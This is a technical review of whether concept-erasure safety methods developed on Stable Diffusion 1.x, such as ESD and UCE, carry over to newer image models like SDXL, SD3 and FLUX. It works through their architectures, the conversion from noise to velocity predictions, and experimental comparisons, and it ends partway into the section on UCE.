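# Whether safety methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.x carry over to newer image models

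## Stable Diffusion 1.x, the models that followed it, and concept erasure

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from written prompts. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 (together, SD 1.x) came out in 2022 with open weights, so anyone can download the trained network, run it and train it further. A company that serves images from its own machines can refuse a prompt or filter an image, but someone who holds the weights can switch a filter off. Researchers have therefore tried to remove unwanted content from the model itself, an approach called concept erasure. They did most of this work on SD 1.x, but the open models that people now prefer differ from it in almost every part that an erasure method acts on. Whether the old results hold for the newer models depends a good deal on how both kinds of model work.

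### How SD 1.x makes an image

SD 1.x models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, according to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. To reduce the computation, they compressed the image first and removed noise from the compressed version, called the latent. In SD 1.x, an autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, and the latent has four channels, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers), and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

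The network that does the denoising, the denoiser, is a U-Net: a convolutional network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size. During training the software takes the latent of a real image, adds random noise ε in an amount set by the time step t, and has the U-Net predict that noise from the noisy latent zₜ and the encoded prompt c. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

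‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the software starts with noise alone, subtracts part of the predicted noise, and repeats, typically a few dozen times.

SD 1.x encodes the prompt with CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It uses the text network from one version, ViT-L/14, and leaves it unchanged during training. This network outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word).

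These vectors enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers. If φ(zₜ) stands for the image features at some layer, the layer computes

Q = W_Q φ(zₜ), K = W_K c, V = W_V c, output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of each query vector. Every position in the image produces a query Q, compares it with the keys K of all the text tokens, and receives a mixture of the values V, weighted by how well query and key match. The matrices W_K and W_V take nothing but text as input. They are also the only place where the prompt gets into the SD 1.x denoiser, and this makes them a tempting place to intervene.

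One more device, classifier-free guidance, makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. For version 1.4, CompVis dropped the text from 10% of training examples, so the same U-Net can also predict noise without any prompt. At generation time the software makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write this as

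ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, ∅) + α [ε̂(zₜ, c) − ε̂(zₜ, ∅)], with α > 1

where ∅ is the empty prompt. The model card's sample code sets α to 7.5. The bracketed difference works as a direction towards whatever the prompt describes, and several erasure methods use the same difference with its sign reversed.

### What changed in SDXL, SD3 and FLUX

SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, keeps this design but makes it larger. Its U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 860 million in SD 1.x (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). It adds a second, larger CLIP-type text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, and joins the two encoders' outputs so that the U-Net receives 2,048 numbers per token, compared with 768 in SD 1.x. The U-Net also receives a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt, through a route outside cross-attention that SD 1.x doesn't have.

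The cross-attention weights that produce keys and values grew by a larger factor than the U-Net as a whole. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that they make up 2.23% of the U-Net in SD 1.5 (roughly 19 million weights) and 13.27% in SDXL (roughly 345 million). A method that edits these weights therefore has about eighteen times as many to edit in SDXL.

Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with up to 8 billion parameters. The transformer cuts the latent into 2-by-2 patches, turns each patch into a token, and puts image and text tokens into one sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights, but attention runs over the whole sequence (joint attention),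 so text and image tokens attend to each other. Every cross-attention layer in SD 1.x gets the same fixed encoding of the prompt, whereas SD3 updates its representation of the prompt from block to block with information from the image. SD3 also has three text encoders, which *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists as the two from SDXL plus T5-XXL, a language model that Google trained on text alone.

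Black Forest Labs, whose staff includes Rombach, Blattmann and Esser, released FLUX.1 in August 2024. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts with blocks like SD3's, which have separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 blocks that use the same weights for both. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, and its latent has 16 channels, compared with four in Stable Diffusion 1.x. The open version, FLUX.1 dev, encodes text with both CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL (*Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing*, 2026).

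| Model | Year | Denoiser parameters | Text encoders | How text meets image | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 and 1.5 | 2022 | 860 million | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Cross-attention in a U-Net | Noise |
| SDXL | 2023 | 2.6 billion | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Cross-attention in a U-Net, plus a pooled vector | Noise |
| SD3 | 2024 | Up to 8 billion | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, T5-XXL | Joint attention, separate weights | Velocity |
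| FLUX.1 | 2024 | 12 billion | CLIP ViT-L/14, T5-XXL | Joint attention, partly shared weights | Velocity |

The last column looks like the deepest break, but it is probably the easiest to bridge. SD3 and FLUX use flow matching. In training, the noisy latent is a straight-line mixture of the clean latent x₀ and the noise,

zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity, the rate at which zₜ changes along that line, which is ε − x₀. SD 1.x also mixes image and noise, but in proportions that trace a curve, and it predicts ε. The two predictions carry the same information. A line of algebra on the formula above turns a predicted velocity v̂ into a predicted noise:

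ε̂ = zₜ + (1 − t)v̂

Esser and colleagues derive the general conversion between noise and velocity predictions and show that a velocity loss is a noise loss with different weights on the time steps. An erasure method that compares two noise predictions for the same noisy latent can therefore compare two velocities instead, and the two differences are the same up to a factor of 1 − t. When Esser and colleagues ranked 61 training recipes, plain straight-path training, which predicts velocity, ranked behind ordinary noise prediction (average rank 5.67 against 2.88). It took the lead only when they trained more heavily on the middle time steps.

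Joint attention has no equivalent step that processes the prompt text alone. In SD3, text tokens still have their own key and value weights, but after the first block the tokens already contain information from the image. In FLUX's later blocks, text and image tokens share the same weights. Guidance can also differ. Black Forest Labs distilled FLUX.1 Kontext dev, its open editing model, so that one pass through the network gives the result that guidance would otherwise compute from two. Methods that rely on separate predictions with and without a prompt have to account for this change.

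All four models in the table are old by late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* calculates Elo ratings from people's choices between pairs of images. In late September 2026, its highest-rated open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, at 1035. Ideogram 4.0 in its quality setting had 1011 and FLUX.2 dev had 1000. FLUX.1 dev had 841, SDXL had 677, and SD 1.5 had 455, the lowest of 165 entries. Under the standard Elo formula, the 580-point gap between Qwen-Image-2.1 and SD 1.5 means that viewers would prefer Qwen-Image-2.1 in about 97 of 100 comparisons.

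More open models came out that autumn. Black Forest Labs released one with 5.6 billion parameters in October. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the company ranks it first in its own tests, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 (7 billion) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion). The Chinese company MiniMax released a model for making and editing images in November, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026).

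Size no longer distinguishes the newest models. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, presented the first Qwen-Image as a joint-attention transformer. It had 20 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as Qwen-Image-2.1, the version that now leads. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) describes the newer version as one model for both making and editing pictures. Text encoders have also moved further from CLIP. According to an image generation guide from the University of Virginia, FLUX.2, which has 32 billion parameters, uses the general-purpose language model Mistral Small instead of CLIP.

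One recent image model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, does not use diffusion. NVIDIA published its weights for non-commercial research on 25 November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), the model has about 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active at a time, and produces visual tokens one after another, as a language model produces words, before a decoder turns them into a picture. An erasure method that alters a noise prediction has no obvious counterpart in such a model.

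### Concept erasure and tamper resistance

CompVis trained SD 1.x on images collected from the web, including adult material, and according to its model card the model "is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms". Developers could filter the data and retrain, but the original training took 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs, according to the card, which is a lot of computation to repeat for each new objection. Concept erasure takes less computation. It changes a trained model, or how the model is run, so that it no longer depicts a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Most methods work by substitution. For example, given a prompt for a Van Gogh painting, the altered model produces roughly what the original would have produced for a prompt that names only "artist", or for no prompt at all.

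The methods fall into four families. Some retrain the denoiser until its prediction for an unwanted prompt matches the original model's prediction for a harmless one; ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) is the best-known example. Closed-form methods such as UCE (Unified Concept Editing) solve an equation for new cross-attention weights and need no training loop. Text-encoder edits such as Safe-CLIP change CLIP so that an unwanted prompt gets nearly the same encoding as a harmless one. Run-time methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion leave all the weights unchanged and alter the guidance, the encoded prompt or the prompt itself each time the model makes an image.

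Researchers disagree on this division. Kim and Qi classify MACE, a method that removes up to 100 concepts at once, as closed-form, while Deng and colleagues classify it as adapter-based. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that work on attention. For moving a method to another backbone (the pretrained model to which a safety method is applied), it seems more useful to classify methods by the part of the model they alter, because the newer models changed those parts.

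When a model's weights are open, an erasure also has to last after release, because users commonly train such models further. DreamBooth, for example, teaches a model a particular person or object from a handful of photographs, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights while leaving the existing ones unchanged. Tamper resistance is how well an erasure survives later changes to the model's weights. Li and colleagues define a narrower property, "erasure persistence". They write the erased model as θₑ = E(θ₀; c), where E is the erasure, θ₀ the original weights and c the concept. The model after a user's training is θ′ = A(θₑ; D), where A is the training and D the user's data. The erasure persists if θ′ still does not depict c when D is unrelated to c.

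Training of that kind, on unrelated data, is benign fine-tuning, while relearning is training that aims to bring the concept back. Relearning is the harder test, so an erasure that survives benign fine-tuning may still fail under it. Run-time steering doesn't change the weights, so further training has no weight change to undo, and the protection lasts for as long as whoever runs the model keeps the steering in place.

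### The usual measures

Most papers report one number for how much of the concept is gone and one or two for how much else the erasure damaged. For objects and styles, the first number usually comes from an image classifier. Kim and Qi define "erasure success rate" as the share of images generated from prompts naming the concept in which the classifier still finds it, so a lower rate is better despite the name. Higher is better for erasure accuracy, which is the share in which the classifier no longer finds the concept.

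Researchers usually measure nudity differently. They generate an image from each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a set of prompts written by real users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and report how many exposed body parts the NudeNet detector marks. Because this is a raw count, it depends on how much nudity the unaltered model produced.

Damage to everything else is harder to pin down. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two large sets of images, often generated pictures and photographs from the COCO collection. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

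FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower score means the images are more alike. CLIP score measures how well each image fits its prompt, by the similarity of their CLIP encodings, and higher is better. Both scores are averages over ordinary prompts, so they can hide damage limited to a few concepts. Kim and Qi point out that erasing Van Gogh's style may also change how the model depicts other Impressionist painters' styles, and that researchers had studied such side effects too little. Neighbour preservation measures the percentage of the model's original ability to depict closely related concepts that survives erasure.

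FID and CLIP score are hard to trust on newer models because neither reflected SDXL's improvement over SD 1.5. In Podell and colleagues' user study, people picked one of two SDXL versions as their favourite 85% of the time and SD 1.5 8% of the time. An erasure could presumably destroy a good part of that improvement without changing either score much.

All of these measures evaluate the images a model generates from ordinary prompts. Many papers also report an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to recover the concept that succeed. Deng and colleagues also test whether the denoiser can still reconstruct the concept without using the prompt. On SD 1.5, they found that methods that held up well against hostile prompts still failed this test. Because "erased" can mean several things, a comparison between two backbones is fair only if it uses the same definition for both.

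### Three questions about external validity

External validity is whether a result found in one test setting holds in the settings where people want to apply it. Here the test setting is mostly SD 1.x, and the settings of interest are SDXL, SD3, FLUX and their successors. It helps to ask separately whether a method runs on the new model, whether it works as well there, and whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

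A method can run unchanged on a new model only if the model has the parts the method needs. One that rewrites W_K and W_V, for example, needs layers in which those matrices take in only text. If those layers are missing, someone has to write a port, a version of the method adapted to a backbone it was not written for. They must decide, for instance, which of FLUX's blocks to alter or which encoder's output to treat as the prompt. Two teams can make different decisions and report both results under the same name. Kim and Qi expected text-encoder edits to transfer to any denoiser that uses the same CLIP, and called run-time methods "model-agnostic". These claims are about whether the methods run and don't address how much of the concept they remove.

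To tell whether an erasure method works as well on a new model as on an old one, we need to know how often each model produced the concept before erasure. Suppose a classifier finds the concept in 90% of the old model's images before erasure and 10% after, while the new model goes from 30% to 10%. The method removed far less from the new model, even though the final rates are the same. This matters in practice because some developers now build in safeguards that can lower the starting rate. Batifol and colleagues, for example, trained FLUX.1 Kontext not to produce non-consensual intimate imagery. Fan and colleagues report that older erasure methods often fail to carry over to flow-matching transformers, though they were presenting a replacement for those methods.

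The ranking of methods could stay the same on newer models even if their performance does not. If method A left the concept in 5% of images on SD 1.x and 25% on FLUX, while method B left it in 15% and 40%, both would have become much worse, but A would still be ahead. A researcher who chose A based on SD 1.x results would have chosen correctly, although a company that promised its users 5% would have broken that promise. If the ranking reversed instead, SD 1.x would be a poor test even for choosing between methods, which would be more damaging for the existing literature.

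All three questions also apply to tamper resistance, where the answers may differ. An erasure method ported to FLUX could suppress a concept as completely as the original did in SD 1.x, but later training could still undo the suppression sooner, because the network is larger, text passes through it differently, and users train different parts of it.

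## Retraining the denoiser to avoid a concept

ESD, the best-known retraining method, depends less on the specific components of SD 1.x than most erasure methods do. It needs a denoiser that can make predictions from a noisy latent with and without a prompt. SDXL, SD3 and FLUX can all do this, though FLUX needs some care. ESD's mathematics therefore carries over to newer models without much trouble, but its results on FLUX are less encouraging, mainly because of its effect on related concepts.

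### How ESD works

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted an edited model that generates an image x with probability

P(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c | x)^η

P\* is the original model, c is the unwanted concept and η is the strength of the erasure. P\*(c | x) is the original model's probability that image x shows c. The more clearly an image shows the concept, such as Van Gogh's style, the more the erasure lowers its probability relative to other images.

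Two facts turn this wish into something a network can learn. By Bayes' rule, P\*(c | x) is proportional to P\*(x | c) / P\*(x). And a diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the gradient of the log probability of the noisy image. Taking logs and gradients therefore turns the division into a subtraction between noise predictions:

ε_target = ε\*(∅) − η[ε\*(c) − ε\*(∅)]

The original model makes both predictions on the right from the same noisy latent, one with the concept's name as the prompt and one with no prompt. The difference in brackets is the concept direction, which classifier-free guidance also amplifies. Adding this direction to ε\*(∅) gives the original model's prediction for the concept. With η = 1, the ESD target is the same distance from ε\*(∅) in the opposite direction.

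Training starts with two copies of the denoiser, one of which stays frozen. At each step, the trainable copy takes random noise part of the way towards an image of the concept. The frozen copy makes its two predictions for that half-finished latent, and the software combines them into the target. The trainable copy then gets a small update that reduces the loss

‖ε̂(c) − ε_target‖²

where ε̂(c) is its own prediction for the concept. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one latent at a time. They needed no pictures, only the concept's name, because the frozen copy supplies everything else.

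Guidance strengthens the effect when the edited model generates images. If the model matches its training target exactly and its no-prompt prediction is unchanged, guidance at scale α gives ε\*(∅) minus αη times the concept direction. At the usual scale of 7.5, a prompt that names the concept therefore pushes the image strongly away from it.

Results depend heavily on which weights are trained. One version, ESD-x, trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends mostly on whether the prompt names the concept. ESD-u instead trains the rest of the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, parts of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures mostly unchanged. They recommended ESD-x for erasing artists' styles but preferred ESD-u for nudity, since a prompt can lead to a nude picture without mentioning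 nudity.

On SD 1.4, ESD-u cut the number of I2P images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. The results for objects were more mixed. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with a different ImageNet category erased, and used an image classifier to check 500 pictures per category. On average, the classifier's accuracy on the erased category fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" cut accuracy on that category from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also cut accuracy on the others from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" only cut accuracy on that category from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model sometimes removed the crosses and kept the building.

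Raising η erases more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. For nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%. ESD therefore damaged other concepts even on the model it was designed for, so a fair test on a newer model has to measure that damage as well as the erasure.

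### From noise to velocity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, used ESD as a baseline on SD 1.4 but left it out of their FLUX experiments. They explained that ESD operates on predicted noise while flow-matching models predict vector fields, "making ESD incompatible with these experiments". Their FLUX comparison therefore includes only UCE and their own method.

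The reason doesn't hold up. The conversion from velocity to noise for SD3 and FLUX, ε = zₜ + (1 − t)v, rearranges to

v = (ε − zₜ) / (1 − t)

Apply this to the frozen model's two predictions and subtract one from the other. Both predictions are for the same noisy latent, so zₜ cancels:

v\*(c) − v\*(∅) = [ε\*(c) − ε\*(∅)] / (1 − t)

The concept direction in velocities is thus the concept direction in noise, divided by 1 − t. At t = 0.8, for example, it is five times as long and points the same way. The whole ESD target carries over too. It consists of (1 + η) times one noise prediction minus η times the other, and those weights add up to one, so converting it subtracts exactly one zₜ:

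(ε_target − zₜ) / (1 − t) = v\*(∅) − η[v\*(c) − v\*(∅)]

This is ESD's formula with v in place of ε and the same η.

Predicting velocity instead of noise does change how heavily the loss weights errors at each timestep. The squared error in velocities equals the squared error in noise divided by (1 − t)², so the velocity loss weights an error four times as heavily as the noise loss halfway along the path, and a hundred times as heavily at t = 0.9. A network that could match the target exactly would learn the same predictions with either loss. Real networks can't, so the velocity version probably erases more at the noisy early steps and less at the late ones, unless the developer adjusts the weights. At t = 1, where the latent is pure noise, the correct noise prediction is zₜ itself whatever the prompt, so only the velocity version has a usable target there.

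Other researchers had already been using the velocity version. Fan and colleagues train FLUX with

‖v̂(c) − (v\*(∅) − η[v\*(c) − v\*(∅)])‖²

as one of several losses in EraseAnything++. The first version of the method comes from Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *EraseAnything*. The formula they printed can't be right as it stands, since it subtracts a squared length (a single number) from a velocity (a vector), but they described the same idea and set η to 1. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, write ESD's loss in velocities as well, and they include ESD in their tests of FLUX and SD3.5 models. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything's loss as ESD adapted to velocity predictions.

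Zhang and colleagues may mean only that nobody can run the original ESD on FLUX without making decisions of their own. That is true, and the difficulty is in choosing which layers to train. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so ESD-x has nothing to train. ESD-u is also hard to apply, because it is supposed to train the layers that work independently of the prompt, and in FLUX the text and image tokens attend to each other in every block. For EraseAnything, Gao and colleagues trained the query and key weights that act on text tokens in FLUX's first group of blocks. They used LoRA, which added only 3.57 MB per concept.

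Gao and colleagues also ported the original ESD to FLUX.1 dev. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 605 instances of explicit content from the unaltered model and 506 after ESD, a reduction of 16%, compared with the 83% Gandikota and colleagues reported on SD 1.4. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of older methods partly to FLUX's lack of cross-attention layers. For nudity this explanation seems incomplete, because Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u, which doesn't change the cross-attention layers. The port may have trained an unsuitable set of weights. Without a comparison of several choices of weights on FLUX, we can't tell whether the port or the method is at fault.

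### Guidance inside FLUX.1 dev

ESD needs a prediction without a prompt, and FLUX.1 dev, like FLUX.1 Kontext dev, has guidance built into its weights. Black Forest Labs distilled it from a closed model, FLUX.1 pro, and the user supplies the guidance scale w as an extra input. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) gives the result as

v_FLUX(c, w) ≈ v(∅) + w[v(c) − v(∅)]

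where the velocities on the right are those of an ordinary model without built-in guidance. With an empty prompt in place of c, the bracket becomes zero and the output is v(∅) at any guidance scale. The null-prompt term in ESD is therefore safe, provided that the distillation worked well for empty prompts. A developer can check this by changing w with an empty prompt and seeing whether the output moves.

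The complication is in the other term. Subtracting the empty-prompt output from the output for the concept gives w times the ordinary concept direction. ESD's target becomes

v(∅) − ηw[v(c) − v(∅)]

so the strength of the erasure is ηw. At a guidance scale of 3.5, which Ziv and Sharif use as the default for FLUX.1 dev, η = 1 sets the same target that η = 3.5 would set on a model without built-in guidance. Two teams can both report η = 1 and train towards quite different targets.

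This also doesn't make η = 1 stronger on FLUX.1 dev than on SD 1.4, because SD 1.4 multiplies the learned push by 7.5 when it generates an image, while FLUX.1 dev normally applies no external guidance. If a team trains at w = 1 and then generates at 3.5, the result depends on how well the edit carries over to a guidance setting not used in training. Matching η is nearly useless for comparing erasures across backbones. It makes more sense to match how much of the concept each erasure removes.

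SD3.5 Large doesn't raise this problem because it uses ordinary two-pass guidance. It is harder to erase concepts from models that generate an image in one to four steps. Developers often train these to imitate a guided model directly, which fixes the guidance in the weights and leaves no scale to set. Ziv and Sharif compared such models with the slower ones they came from and found that the concept direction had changed in angle as well as length, so no choice of η can fully correct it. Existing erasure methods also worked much less well on the faster models.

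### Thirteen methods on SD 1.4

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of ESD across backbones in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They began on SD 1.4, applying thirteen erasure methods to five concepts (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle). For each concept they generated about 200 images from each of four kinds of prompt: those that named the concept, those that named a related concept, those that named an unrelated one as a control, and those that hinted at the concept without naming it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. A CLIP classifier picked the best label for each image from a list of 65. In a check on labelled images, it recognised the five concepts 97.0% of the time.

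The averages over the five concepts, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Approach | Erasure accuracy | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed-form edit | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| RECE | Closed-form edit | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| ESD | Retraining | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | Retraining | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| EDiff | Retraining | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Retraining | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| TRUST | Retraining | 94.2 | 76.4 |
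| AdvUnlearn | Retraining against hostile prompts | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| STEREO | Retraining against hostile prompts | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | Run-time | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| SAeUron (four concepts) | Run-time | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Run-time | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SAFREE | Run-time | 91.4 | 64.7 |

No method scored both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbouring concepts, though TRUST came closest. All the methods except STEREO kept more than 85% of the original model's ability to depict unrelated concepts, so the damage was fairly local.

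### Overlap between concepts

Wang and colleagues argue that this trade-off comes from the way the model represents concepts, so that a cleverer algorithm can't remove it entirely. Their argument starts with the activations (internal values) in one cross-attention layer, midway through generation. Every prompt that produces a dog gives one point in this space, and together the points form a region for "dog". The overlap coefficient κ is the share of that region, slightly thickened, that other concepts' regions also cover:

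κ = volume(target region ∩ all other regions) / volume(target region)

These volumes can't be measured directly in a space with so many dimensions, so κ is estimated from samples. The target's neighbours are the related concepts whose average activations are closest to its own. The estimate is the fraction of the target's points that lie within a set distance of at least one point from those neighbours. That distance is the typical spread of the target's own points. On SD 1.4, the estimates were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

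Their theorem connects κ with two other quantities. An erasure has robustness ε (here a probability, unrelated to the noise ε above) if no prompt produces the concept with a probability above ε. The preservation error γ is a limit on how far the erasure moves the activations for other concepts' prompts, on average. The theorem gives

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how quickly the probability of depicting a concept can change as the activations change. To see where this comes from, suppose a prompt originally produces a dog with near certainty. Erasure must bring that probability down to ε, a change of 1 − ε, and so it has to move the activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so the erasure moves their activations too. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) rules out perfect preservation (γ = 0).

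The last step of that argument is the weakest. If a concept shared its whole region with just one of a thousand other concepts, κ would be 1, but the erasure would disturb only about a thousandth of the other concepts' prompts. Wang and colleagues need a further regularity assumption to get from κ to the fraction of prompts disturbed. The size of the minimum damage is also uncertain, because their two estimates of L, 0.174 and about 0.0034, differ by a factor of around 50. They say the estimates differ because the larger one averages over many kinds of prompt, while the smaller one describes activations close to the erased concept. The theorem gives good reason to think some damage is unavoidable, but much less information about how much.

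κ is a better rough guide to which concepts will have poor neighbour preservation. STEREO's neighbour preservation fell with each increase in κ, from 32.0% for castle to 1.8% for dog. Across five more concepts and four methods, average preservation also fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

ESD on SD 1.4 fits the theorem less well. It preserved neighbours best when erasing dog (93.5%), the concept with the highest overlap, and worst when erasing bear (58.0%). This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ESD erased dog only partly, and a weak erasure may do little damage under the theorem. But ESD also moved the activations of dog's neighbours further than those of any other concept's neighbours, and the classifier still recognised the pictures. So γ can be a poor stand-in for what a user would notice.

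### ESD on SDXL and FLUX

Wang and colleagues applied only one of the thirteen methods, ESD, to newer backbones, and only for three concepts. The table gives percentages. The control figures for SDXL are derived from the gap they report between controls and neighbours.

| Erased concept | Model | Erasure accuracy | Neighbour preservation | Unrelated controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | SD 1.4 | 75 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
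| Dog | SDXL | 77 | 77.1 | 100 |
| Dog | FLUX | 78 | 35.6 | 96.9 |
| Cat | SD 1.4 | 66 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| Cat | SDXL | 99 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Cat | FLUX | 83 | 37.8 | 95.3 |
| Castle | SD 1.4 | 88 | 83.0 | 99.0 |
| Castle | SDXL | 91 | 85.0 | 100 |
| Castle | FLUX | 85 | 40.5 | 98.9 |

Wang and colleagues draw attention to the dog rows, where erasure accuracy hardly changes but preservation drops at each step. Erasure accuracy and unrelated controls alone would suggest that ESD transfers almost perfectly. But dog is an odd example, because its neighbours in this test include puppy, labrador, beagle, husky and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that still draws labradors on request hasn't lost much of the concept, so the 93.5% preservation on SD 1.4 may partly reflect a failure to erase, and some of the loss on FLUX could be successful erasure. Results from prompts that only hint at a dog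 support this reading. ESD reduced the share of these that produced a dog from 27.0% to 17.5% on SD 1.4 and from 26.5% to 8.5% on FLUX, so the erasure went considerably further on FLUX even though the two match on direct prompts.

Cat and castle are better evidence of unwanted damage than dog, because most of their neighbours are different things (lynx, leopard and tiger for cat; palace, cathedral and manor for castle). For both concepts, ESD erased and preserved better on SDXL than on SD 1.4, so only the dog rows suggest a steady decline from model to model. On FLUX, neighbour preservation drops sharply to about 40% for all three concepts, while preservation of the unrelated controls stays above 95%.

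The choice of layers to train is one possible cause. On SD 1.4, switching from ESD-x to ESD-u was enough to make erasing one artist affect others, and any port to FLUX has to choose from layers that handle text and image together. FLUX's built-in guidance could also have made the erasure stronger than η suggests. Or FLUX might represent related concepts closer together, in which case any thorough erasure would do similar damage.

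The overlap coefficient, κ, should have provided a test of that last possibility. Wang and colleagues computed it on SDXL as before, and preservation again fell as overlap rose, with κ at 0.65 for cat, 0.72 for castle and 0.92 for dog. This is mild support, because three concepts would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Castle's overlap had been only 0.27 on SD 1.4, so a developer can't reuse the old model's estimates for the new one.

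The overlap estimate failed on FLUX. FLUX has no cross-attention layer to measure, so Wang and colleagues used activations from joint attention and got estimates of 1.00 for dog and 0.97 for both cat and castle. As a check, they tried two unrelated concepts, airplane and teapot, and got 0.99 in one direction and 1.00 in the other. The average activations for these two concepts were only 0.011 apart. The estimator counts a point as shared if its distance from some other concept's point is within the target's normal spread, so nearly every point counts when the activations are this close together. Most of what these activations contain is probably common to all pictures, which hides the small part that separates an airplane from a teapot. A value near 1 on FLUX therefore doesn't mean that its concepts overlap, and Wang and colleagues treat the link between overlap and damage as untested there.

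They also warn that neighbour preservation isn't strictly comparable across models, because the models produce different kinds of images. Dividing by each model's original score corrects for how often it could draw a lynx before the erasure, but not for how easily the classifier recognised that lynx. If one model's lynxes were only just recognisable, a small change in the picture could lower its score much more than another model's. This makes the smaller differences between SD 1.4 and SDXL hard to interpret. But it seems unlikely to explain a fall of more than 40 points on FLUX for every concept tested, particularly when the same classifier still recognised almost all the unrelated controls.

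The experiments tested the other twelve methods only on SD 1.4, so they don't show whether FLUX is difficult for erasure methods in general or just for ESD. On SD 1.4, UCE removed about as much of the target concept as ESD did and preserved more of the neighbouring concepts, but developers can't tell from these experiments whether it would keep that advantage on FLUX.

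## Editing cross-attention weights directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, which erases a concept by replacing some of the model's weight matrices with the exact solution of a least-squares problem. The problem involves only text vectors, so UCE works the same way whether the denoiser predicts noise or velocity. But it needs a layer that multiplies a known text vector by a matrix. SDXL has these layers in the same place as SD 1.x. SD3 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention layers, so a developer has to decide what to edit instead.

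### The least-squares edit

A cross-attention layer turns each text vector c into a key W_K c and a value W_V c. UCE edits both matrices in the same way, so W can stand for either one and W₀ for its original version. The user lists some concepts to erase, each with a substitute, and some to preserve. In one example from the public code for *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, the user erases Van Gogh and Picasso, substitutes "art" for both, and preserves Monet, Rembrandt and Warhol. If cᵢ is the vector for an erased concept, cᵢ\* the vector for its substitute and pⱼ the vector for a preserved concept, UCE looks for the W that minimises

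Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ\*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

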